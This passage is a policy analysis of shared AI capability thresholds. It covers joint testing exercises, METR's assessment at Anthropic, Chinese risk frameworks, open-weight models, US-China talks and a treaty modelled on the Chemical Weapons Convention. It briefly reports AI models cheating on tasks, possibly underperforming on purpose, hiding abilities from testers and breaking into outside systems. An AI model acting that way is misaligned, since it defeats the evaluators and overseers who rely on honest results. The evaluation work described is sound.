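In the November 2024 exercise, members tested a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. NIST reports that the members documented their methods so they could discuss how the differences affected the results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes how members examined in February 2025 how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

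The July 2025 exercise was about AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. One part covered cyberattacks, and the other covered fraud and leaks of private information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes put together 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks and translated them from English into eight other languages. Two models attempted the tasks. Two other models and human graders then marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the institutes calculated how often a model's mark differed from a human's.

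This measure probably understates disagreement about severity. If a human rated an agent's fraud as partly carried out and a grading model rated it as completed, the institutes counted them as agreeing, because both ratings were fails. On a scale with several levels, the same difference might produce two different ratings. The institutes also left out cases that human graders couldn't classify, which are likely to be among the most disputed.

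The exercise was also not designed to show whether two institutes would rate a model alike. Singapore ran the main tests for fraud and leaks, and participants then analyzed the results in their own languages. Seah and colleagues state that the aim was to understand methodological problems, and that the models' scores were not the main focus.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of what its members had learned into guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance recommends that evaluators always score different models' answers by the same rules, but it is more flexible about how they obtain the answers, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out much less from another. A fair comparison may therefore require putting equal effort into prompting each model while using different prompts.

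The guidance covers tests that a computer can grade. It excludes uplift trials, most tests of agents and the interpretation of results, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. Evaluators who followed it closely should get more similar scores, but they would still have to decide for themselves what level a score implies.

### An outside evaluator at Anthropic

METR came closer to a real test of agreement in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings. Capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

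Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so METR's best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, with plausible values on both sides. Cotra concluded from the findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic had said in August that it had not, but it was judging an earlier period, so the two views don't strictly conflict. Still, the example shows that a precise numerical threshold helps little when the measurement is this uncertain.

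Access to models also affected the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier figure of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once it included recent models that Anthropic used internally. An assessor who could test only public models would have found less acceleration.

Other assessors can't fully check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it even with full access.

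Outside evaluators need the developer's help even for more ordinary tests. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it had cheated on many tasks.

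### Which remedies would help

People who want assessors to agree usually propose shared tests, a common standard for elicitation or a neutral tester, each of which addresses a different source of disagreement.

A shared set of tests would stop one assessor from using a quiz while another ran a laboratory trial. It would also reduce the chance differences in results that come from giving models different tasks. The organizers would have to keep the questions secret, so that developers couldn't train on them, and replace them as models improved. They would also need to agree on a threat model first, because the choice of tests depends on it.

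An elicitation standard would have to specify the model version, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. This looks like the easiest improvement, since Mythos Preview's results varied with several of these factors. The standard would need regular updates, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

If a single neutral body ran the tests and assigned the levels, Alder and Birch would no longer end up with different ratings just because one was more cautious. The neutral body would still have to choose how much doubt to accept. Its ratings would be consistent but could all be wrong in the same way, so outsiders would need to see enough of the evidence to challenge them.

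| Source of disagreement | Most useful remedy | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A written description of the attacker and the attack; none of the three proposals supplies one | Attacks that nobody foresaw |
| Choice of test | Shared tests | The gap between tests and real attacks |
| Elicitation and scoring | A common elicitation standard | Better techniques discovered later |
| Luck | More tasks in the shared tests | Models very close to the pass mark |
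| Interpretation of the results | A neutral tester with full access | Evidence that supports more than one reading |
| Caution | A stated rule on how much doubt is enough, or one body that assigns all levels | Disagreement about the probability itself |

These remedies should work best in cybersecurity, where assessors can repeat a test many times and a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. In biology, assessors could agree on a set of written questions fairly easily, but they could rarely repeat a large laboratory trial. For automated AI research, AI companies hold the most informative evidence. METR and Anthropic found it hard to interpret even when they examined it together.

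## Whether China and other developers would accept the same lines

An international scale would have to work for more developers than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some other American companies define their thresholds quite differently, and Chinese developers publish powerful models that anyone can download. Even if assessors agreed perfectly about American models, they could therefore leave much of the danger uncovered.

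### China's yellow and red lines

The closest Chinese counterpart to the three schemes is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, released it in July 2025 for other developers to adopt.

A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model may be approaching one. The two lines separate green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone with standard precautions. In the yellow zone they need stronger safeguards and authorization, and in the red zone they may have to restrict development or release. The yellow line draws partly on American practice, since *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presented it as a complement to safeguard schemes such as Anthropic's.

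*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" as one biological red line. This is close to OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, which also concern people who couldn't otherwise make a weapon. However, OpenAI may release a High model once it has adequate safeguards, whereas crossing a red line can stop a release altogether. A High model with such safeguards probably belongs in the yellow zone, so a crosswalk that matched "High" with "red" would be misleading.

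Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published results. Its July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covered seven risk areas and found that no model had crossed a red line. The most common warning was for persuasion, where most models had crossed the yellow line. None had crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. At the time, none of the three American companies had a level for persuasion. OpenAI had stopped grading it three months earlier, and Google DeepMind didn't add its manipulation level until that September.

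An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), followed in February and covered five areas. It added 17 difficult cyber scenarios and a method that uses simulated attackers and defenders to patch flaws automatically. Both assessments came out before GPT-6 Astra, so they provide little evidence of where the strongest models of late 2026 would fall.

### How the Chinese government grades risk

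China's official document has a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a committee that writes many of China's AI standards, and the national computer emergency response center released version 2.0 in September 2025. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework recognizes several of the dangers that the American schemes cover. It warns that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). It also calls for people to keep the final say over AI systems, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

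China's official framework grades risk by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Because two of these factors describe use, the same model can have several grades. A model that books appointments for one clinic should get a lower grade than the same model running a power grid. The American thresholds for weapons concern what a terrorist who obtained the weights could learn, which is the same for both copies.

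Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as fairly high-level and say it leaves the details to each sector's regulators. TC260 began recruiting organizations to draft a formal standard ten days after releasing version 2.0. In July 2026 it published a draft for comment, which grades AI applications. Mok (2026) summarizes the draft in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*.

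TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) keeps the three grading factors and puts more weight on risks from AI agents. It cites reports of models hiding their abilities from testers and breaking into real outside systems. It also supports research on common rules for catastrophic AI risks and calls for countries to coordinate their technical standards. These positions leave room for shared thresholds, but the framework doesn't propose any.

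Neither version is binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still use version 3.0 to assess companies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese companies have signed joint safety commitments of their own. The 2025 version, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, calls for them to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields" more thoroughly and to prevent it in high-risk scenarios, which the paper interprets as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. But a company could meet this commitment without deciding which capability would make a model too dangerous to release.

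Zhipu AI promised at Seoul to set thresholds, and two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, made the same promise later. None of the three was on METR's list of published policies in December 2025.

Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer now called Z.AI, has since gone further. In November 2026 it and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) for models with downloadable weights. The framework adopts the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework. Following it would sometimes require Z.AI to withhold a model, but its practices are recommendations and don't bind the company.

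### Which lines are close

| Domain | Chinese frameworks | Nearest American thresholds | Match in substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Shanghai red lines; official warning about terrorists | OpenAI High; Anthropic's known-weapons threshold; Google DeepMind's weapons CCL | Close on the danger, different on what follows |
| Cyberattacks | Shanghai red lines; official warnings about unskilled attackers and autonomous attacks | OpenAI High and Critical; Google DeepMind's cyber CCL | Close on the danger, with no shared cutoff |
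| Manipulation | Shanghai red lines | Google DeepMind's exploratory CCL | Partial; OpenAI and Anthropic have no level |
| Loss of control | Shanghai red lines; official principle of human control | Google DeepMind's TCL; Anthropic's misalignment threshold | Similar worry, different tests |
| AI research | A risk area in the 2025 Shanghai assessment | Thresholds at all three companies | Weak: "uncontrolled" research is a different test from faster research |

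Chinese regulators and American companies seem to have much the same cyber dangers in mind, though they describe them in different formats. TC260 warns that AI lets people launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that agents can carry out attacks on their own. The Frontier Model Forum's two core cyber thresholds also concern unskilled attackers and fully automated attacks. But neither group has specified how difficult the attack must be in terms the other could use.

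Their priorities differ more. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax, ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It treats catastrophic risks as less well understood and recommends preparing for them in advance. A scale limited to catastrophic risks would therefore leave out much of what its Chinese users most want to control.

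### Meta and xAI

Meta's outcome-based threshold, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), depends on whether a model can "uniquely enable" at least one complete catastrophic scenario. This wording is from 2025, when Meta's framework was at version 1.1.

Suppose an attack has four steps: choosing a pathogen, obtaining it, growing it and spreading it. A model that gave novices excellent help with the first three might reach OpenAI's High level, which concerns creating a threat. But it wouldn't meet Meta's threshold if novices still couldn't spread the pathogen, because the scenario would be incomplete.

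The word "uniquely" makes a model's rating depend on other companies' models. If Alder, one of the invented companies from earlier, released a model that made the whole attack possible, that model would cross the threshold. If Birch released an equally capable model a month later, it could argue that its model enabled nothing new. On a common scale, both models would need the same rating, and Birch would have to account for Alder's release later, when deciding what to do about the risk.

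Outcome-based thresholds have an advantage for negotiators, because governments may find it easier to agree that a particular attack must never happen than on a score in a virology test. They could agree on scenarios like Meta's and still measure each step of a scenario separately.

xAI's thresholds, as the Future of Life Institute recorded them in 2025, mostly measure behavior. For biological and chemical risks, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. For loss of control, it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A model that knew exactly how to make a nerve agent could pass the first test by refusing to explain. That is useful evidence about xAI's safeguards, but it can't be converted into one of OpenAI's levels, which describe what the model is able to do.

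Willingness to accept outside rules also varies among American companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the signatories to the EU's Code of Practice as of December 2025. They include Amazon, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI, but not Meta or any Chinese developer.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor users, block requests or take the model back. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which may take only a small number of harmful examples, according to Tse and colleagues. An attacker can prompt the model to write those examples.

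A skilled team can strip the safeguards from a large model and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to run, so few attackers need to do this work themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend assessing an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training. Testing only the released version would understate the danger.

They also conclude that an open-weight model should cross a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Suppose, for example, that a model without safeguards would raise a novice's chance of making a weapon by 10 percentage points, and a company's filters stop nine out of ten attempts to use it this way. The closed model then adds about one point on average, while the open-weight version adds all 10. If the limit were three points, only the open-weight version would exceed it.

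A common scale would be simpler if it kept one capability threshold and attached stricter duties to open release. Both versions in the example have the same underlying ability, and different ratings would confuse anyone comparing them. The Frontier Model Forum's separation of capability thresholds from release thresholds allows this. This approach would give much the same protection as Tse and colleagues want, provided that assessors tested both versions without working safeguards.

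#### What developers can do before release

Developers can make some safeguards harder to remove. Tse and colleagues report that filtering dangerous material out of training data is among the most durable defenses, because users can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned, although users can still supply the missing information, such as by connecting the model to a database. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model have worked less well, and in some cases retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone them.

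For a red-zone model, the framework recommends suspending release. For a yellow-zone model, it recommends staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model behind an interface while the developer decides whether to publish the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in a similar way. Citing the danger of misuse, it first gave the model to selected security partners, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

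How much testing a model needs depends partly on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. This makes sense if attackers can already easily get the closed models' abilities, but OpenAI's safeguards keep most of Astra's hacking ability from ordinary users. An open-weight model that only matched Astra could therefore add a great deal of risk.

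Another part of the framework would be hard to use across borders. Tse and colleagues would set the threshold partly by a society's ability to withstand harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on DNA orders. A country with strong defenses might then tolerate a model that endangered its neighbors. Since anyone anywhere can download an open model's weights, an international threshold would have to account for the least prepared countries. In the World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries, fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open models, which suggests that preparation is weak.

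### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The leaders had also discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). By late September officials had held a first dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), even though President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

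When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House version uses the term "Super Intelligence". The governments set the next exchange for November. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

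After the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States and China had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned a more specific agreement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included it, according to Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026).

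Neither the September texts nor these accounts of November mention shared capability thresholds. Officials may have raised the subject privately, but there is no public evidence of it. An incident channel doesn't require thresholds, since one government can warn the other about a runaway agent without agreeing on the model's level. But the governments will have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report, which could give them some practice in defining severity together.

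### Red lines proposed by scientists

Chinese and Western scientists have been more specific than their governments. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have since met five times.

The group's Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its developers and regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. The Venice statement that September called on developers to show their national authorities that their systems wouldn't cross such lines.

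These lines cover nearly the same domains as the company schemes, but they are prohibitions, whereas a company's threshold usually calls for safeguards and lets work continue. The difference now matters in practice. Astra broke into a current browser without human ideas, so it may well be able to carry out a seriously damaging attack by itself. Under a literal reading of the Beijing statement, nobody should have built Astra, but OpenAI released it with extra safeguards.

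The London meeting in April 2026 focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. The signatories of its statement warned that groups with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, as Tsinghua AIR reported in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They asked countries to work together on prevention. The signatories include some of the most prominent AI scientists in both countries, but they can't make commitments for a government or a company.

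### Why each side might agree or refuse

Misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals gives China and the United States a reason to agree. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection by scholars from Tsinghua University's security center, treats such misuse as a serious threat to international peace. The center had discussed the subject that February with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Both governments have joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, so a threshold for AI that helps novices make a known pathogen wouldn't require either to give up anything it openly wants.

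Former American officials told Chow (2026), for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks would also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing could see that as a reason to say little. Assessors need to know what a model can do and how well its safeguards work to place it at a level, and a rival's intelligence service would want the same information.

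China might also fear that common thresholds would preserve an American lead. TC260's latest framework accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to hold back others' development. If American companies passed a threshold first, and strict duties took effect just as Chinese companies reached it, Chinese officials who already see export controls as a way to keep China behind would probably see those duties the same way. The duties would be easier to defend if they applied equally to American models already in use.

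Open weights add to this problem. Tse and colleagues list spreading AI's benefits beyond "a small set of powerful countries and labs" as one advantage of openness. A rule that withheld weights at a given level would restrict Z.AI more than OpenAI, which already offers its strongest models only through an interface. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China still gave more weight to development than to risk, in both practice and rhetoric.

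Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A president who doubts the danger has little reason to accept limits on American companies, especially if he suspects China would evade them.

The motives conflict most over cyberattacks. Both countries depend on software that criminals could attack with a stolen or downloaded model, but their militaries and intelligence services could also use a model that finds unknown flaws. A government could accept a cyber threshold for commercial models but refuse to let anyone test its own models. The World Internet Conference report does not cover military AI.

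## What a treaty would need from a shared scale

A company can reinterpret its own threshold whenever it likes. If a treaty attached duties to that threshold, governments would have to agree on what it meant, and one government could accuse another of hiding a model that had crossed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, has used lists of dangerous chemicals to trigger legal duties since 1997.

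### How the convention sorts chemicals

The convention has three lists, called schedules, of toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention, and its *Annex on Chemicals* gives criteria for each schedule. These cover both how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry needs it.

| Schedule | Typical chemical | What triggers duties |
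|---|---|---|
| 1 | A past weapon, or something similar, with little or no peaceful use | Work at the few kinds of facility allowed to handle it; each country may produce at most one tonne a year |
| 2 | A significant danger that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities | Inspection above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | A past or possible weapon that industry may make in large quantities | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200 |

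Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War but is on Schedule 3 because factories use it to make plastics.

The OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* gives the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit for Schedule 1. The Schedule 2 quantities are in the convention's Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces. The Schedule 3 quantities are in the *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3* from NACWC, India's authority for the convention. According to NACWC's *Thresholds*, inspections generally start at ten times the quantity a site must declare. An AI treaty could also use two levels, with developers declaring a model at the lower one and admitting inspectors at the higher one.

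The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules determine only which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection, not what counts as a chemical weapon. The nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was on none of the schedules, but using it as a weapon still violated the convention. An AI treaty could likewise combine a general duty, such as not helping anyone commit mass murder, with tiers that determine only who must make declarations and admit inspectors. Developers then couldn't treat a gap in the tiers as permission.

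### Changing the lists

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, a single vote against an amendment to the main text defeats it, and every state that votes for it must then ratify it. Members can change the lists of chemicals more easily:

1. A state sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who evaluates the consequences within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, recommends approval or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
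3. The recommendation stands if no state objects within another 90 days.
4. If a state objects, the conference of all members decides at its next session. Two-thirds of those voting are enough if they can't reach consensus.
5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it.

One objection can therefore delay a change but not block it. Members first changed the lists this way after the Salisbury attack. According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed on October 16, 2018 to add two families of chemicals. The council recommended approval in January 2019, one state objected, and the conference approved the change that November. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia had opposed the proposal but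 shifted its position after other members accepted the additions Russia had proposed.

The change took effect on June 7, 2020, 600 days after the proposal. At the pace of late 2026, the AI time horizons that METR measures would grow more than fortyfold in that time. States might accept such a delay for changes to the description of a danger, but they would need a much faster way to change the tests.

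The 2019 decision also exposed a gap in the convention, which didn't specify when a state had to declare a facility that was already working with a newly listed chemical. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave states until October 2, 2020, if the work was to continue the next year. If a facility was already on record, its staff could keep working while the state updated its declaration, instead of stopping for 180 days.

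Whenever an AI treaty added a tier, companies might already be selling models that belonged in it, and people might have downloaded others. The treaty should specify in advance whether those models could stay in use while developers declared them.

### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

A government can tell fairly reliably whether a chemical is on Schedule 1. The 2019 entries describe each family by its molecular structure, down to the number of carbon atoms in its side chains. Laboratories can identify a sample, as OPCW analysts did after Salisbury, and the conference settles disputes over what belongs on the lists. A legal definition of a dangerous model would similarly need precise wording, a stated method for applying it, somebody to settle disputes and a way to update it.

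But a nerve agent has the same structure in every laboratory, while a model's abilities must be inferred from tests. Competent teams can disagree about what those abilities are. A model can also become more dangerous after testing if someone connects it to a better tool. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what its model might do in real use.

AI has no good equivalent of tonnes either, because someone who has one copy of a model's weights can make a thousand more almost for free. The closest is the computing power used to train or run a model.

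The convention also benefits because the deadliest chemical agents have few peaceful uses. GPT-6 Astra can break into hardened software, and companies need the same skill to find their own flaws before criminals do. That skill would fit Schedule 1 for its danger and Schedule 3 for its usefulness. An AI treaty might therefore do better to control who can use such an ability than to ban the model.

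### Company thresholds as legal text

| What a treaty needs | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | Numbers for automated research, but only "significantly help" for known weapons | Some baseline years and numbers, but also "meaningful", "many" and "hardened" | No figures for "severe" or "substantially" |
| A stated method | No specific tests fixed in advance | Warning scores set in advance, followed by "holistic judgment" | Early warning tests and other evidence, with some subjective analysis |
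| Somebody to settle disputes | Its own executives | Its own executives, whom the board can overrule | An internal governance function |
| A way to update | The board approves changes after consulting the trust | Periodic review of the tracked categories | A review at least once a year |

OpenAI comes closest to a stated method, because it sets warning scores before it sees the results. Anthropic has the most precise threshold for automated research.

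None of the schemes lets an outsider overrule a company's finding. That is normal for a voluntary policy, but in a treaty it would leave a state's own companies to decide whether the state was complying.

Companies can also revise their schemes much faster than states can amend a treaty. If a treaty referred to "OpenAI's High level", OpenAI could change the obligations of every member by publishing a new version of its framework. The drafters would therefore have to write their own definition, even if they copied most of it from a company. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep legal definitions separate from their own.

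### Clauses that depend on competitors

A treaty would also have to decide what to do about the clauses that tie each company's duties to its competitors' conduct.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, but OpenAI must then share information showing that its own safeguards are still stronger. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the framework, mentions only release. If a treaty also counted development, a government might justify weaker safeguards by saying it knew from secret intelligence that a foreign laboratory had an unprotected model.

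OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. Its advisory panel considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

Google believes its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field adopts them. It can also take competitors' weaker safeguards into account when it estimates its own risk.

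Anthropic's commitments mostly work the other way, because its duties increase when competitors behave well. Besides its two promises to delay if necessary, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better protection if it could do so at a similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do this. Its promises to delay also don't cover a likely case, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and one close competitor has weak safeguards.

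#### The collective action argument

These clauses address a collective action problem in which all companies would be better off if everyone were careful, but each may lose by being careful alone. Suppose stronger safeguards would cost each of the invented companies from earlier, Alder and Birch, 2 units a year in lost sales. Each company that goes without them adds 1.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost each company 100 units.

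If Alder adopts the safeguards, it pays 2 units and reduces its own expected loss by only 1.5, so it is better off not adopting them. Birch faces the same choice. If both adopt them, each pays 2 units and reduces its expected loss by 3.

Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a careful company could make the world less safe by pausing alone. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In July 2026, Anthropic thought this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

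This argument works only if the company really is more careful than those that would overtake it, and any developer can believe that about itself. OpenAI's training delays in August 2026 also suggest that companies will accept some disadvantage alone, though a delay of a few weeks is much easier to bear than one lasting years.

#### Would a treaty make the clauses unnecessary?

A treaty could remove much of the reason for these clauses. If Alder's and Birch's governments required the safeguards and could check that both companies had them, the companies would no longer lose sales to each other by using them. Inspectors could also provide the evidence Anthropic needs before its promise to match careful competitors applies.

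Some security costs might fall too. Anthropic bases the security it recommends for automated research on the threat from attackers outside a credible safety regime. It argues that developers and states within such a regime needn't treat one another as threats to their model weights. That seems optimistic, since states often spy on their treaty partners.

A developer in a country that hadn't joined the treaty could still release a dangerous model, and nobody could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

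If companies kept their current clauses, one violation could also lead to others. Suppose Birch releases a model with weak safeguards. Under a rule like Google DeepMind's, Alder could argue that its model now adds little risk, and relax its protection. When Birch's government told it to restore its safeguards, Birch could point to Alder. OpenAI's rule would prevent this, because two companies that each had to be more protective than the other couldn't use each other as an excuse.

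A treaty could instead leave this decision to its members. Alder would report Birch, keep its own safeguards in place and wait for them to decide whether any company could relax its safeguards. Governments would probably still insist on a right to withdraw. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a state withdraw with 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

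OpenAI has accepted that companies may need help from governments. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for pacing AI development through cooperation among companies, government intervention and international collaboration, and promises specific proposals soon.

### What published proposals use as a trigger

Several proposals for international agreements start with computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes national rules based on computing power and an international agency to monitor them. Countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips.

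In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, proposed a much stricter agreement. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one-hundredth of the threshold at which California's law applies.

Computing power appeals to drafters because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and because large training runs need many specialized chips, which inspectors can count. Capability tests usually come later, when a dangerous model may already exist.

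But a fixed limit on training compute permits stronger models every year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, then after three years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once taken 2.7 × 10²⁵. The states would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability constant. A limit on training also doesn't capture improvements that come from better tools or from giving a finished model more time to work.

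In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute came closer to proposing capability tiers. A system's tier would depend on how many of three properties it had to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. But Aguirre would use computing power to mark the top tier, which he would prohibit until countries agreed otherwise.

Other proposals would prohibit certain abilities, as Chinese and Western scientists recommended in their 2024 Beijing statement. A prohibition avoids arguments about how many levels to have and which safeguards belong to each. It still needs a test for whether a model has the forbidden ability, and the test matters more when failing it ends the project. A ban on models that can carry out serious cyberattacks would also keep defenders from using them.

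In 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a treaty that combined the approaches. It would require developers above a limit on computing power to undergo audits of their models, security and management, and would let a network of government AI institutes pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

Combining a computing limit with capability tiers seems the most practical approach. The limit would determine which developers must declare their work, just as quantities in tonnes determine who must make declarations under the chemical treaty. Capability tiers would then set what those developers had to do. Models below the limit would still come under a general duty not to cause serious harm.

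### An illustrative clause for cyberattacks

The clause below is invented. It sets a cyber tier close to OpenAI's Critical level.

> **Cyber Tier 2**
>
> 1. A model belongs in this tier if, within 48 hours and without human guidance after the first instruction, it can find previously unknown flaws in three systems on the Reference List and use them to take control of each.
> 2. Testers shall switch off the model's safeguards, give it the tools in Annex A, and test it against the current public release of each system with default protections on.
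> 3. A developer shall report a model once it estimates at least a 10 percent chance that the model meets paragraph 1. The parties shall then treat the model as being in this tier unless the Technical Body finds otherwise.
> 4. If a party disputes a finding, five independent experts shall decide within 30 days. The Technical Body may change the Reference List or Annex A with 30 days' notice, unless one-third of the parties object.

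Astra was a borderline case in early August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had Critical cyber capability but gave no probability. If OpenAI had put the chance at 15 percent, paragraph 3 would have required a report. Another company could have looked at the same tests, honestly put the chance at 5 percent and not reported. An inspector would find it hard to prove the second company wrong.

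By September 1 there was much more evidence. OpenAI reported a perfect score on a test of attacks that use known flaws, which wouldn't count under paragraph 1. In a newer test involving V8, the software Chrome uses to run programs on web pages, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

In the expert-led tests, Astra's browser attack worked after the browser opened a file, and its attack on the operating system started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control. Even with this evidence, two governments could disagree about whether Astra met the definition.

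| Words in the clause | What the parties could dispute about Astra | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "three systems" | The browser and operating system make two. V8 might be a third, or only part of a browser | List each product and state whether its components count |
| "take control" | One attack needed the browser to open a file, and the other needed an account on the computer | State what access the attacker has at the start |
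| "without human guidance" | Experts discovered that the test browser lacked some protections, and Astra then adapted its attack. Telling it what was missing might count as guidance | List what testers may tell the model |
| "previously unknown" | The software's maker or an intelligence agency might already have known about a flaw | Count any flaw that the maker hadn't publicly disclosed |
| "can" | One success might be enough, or the model might have to succeed regularly | Set a number of successes and attempts |

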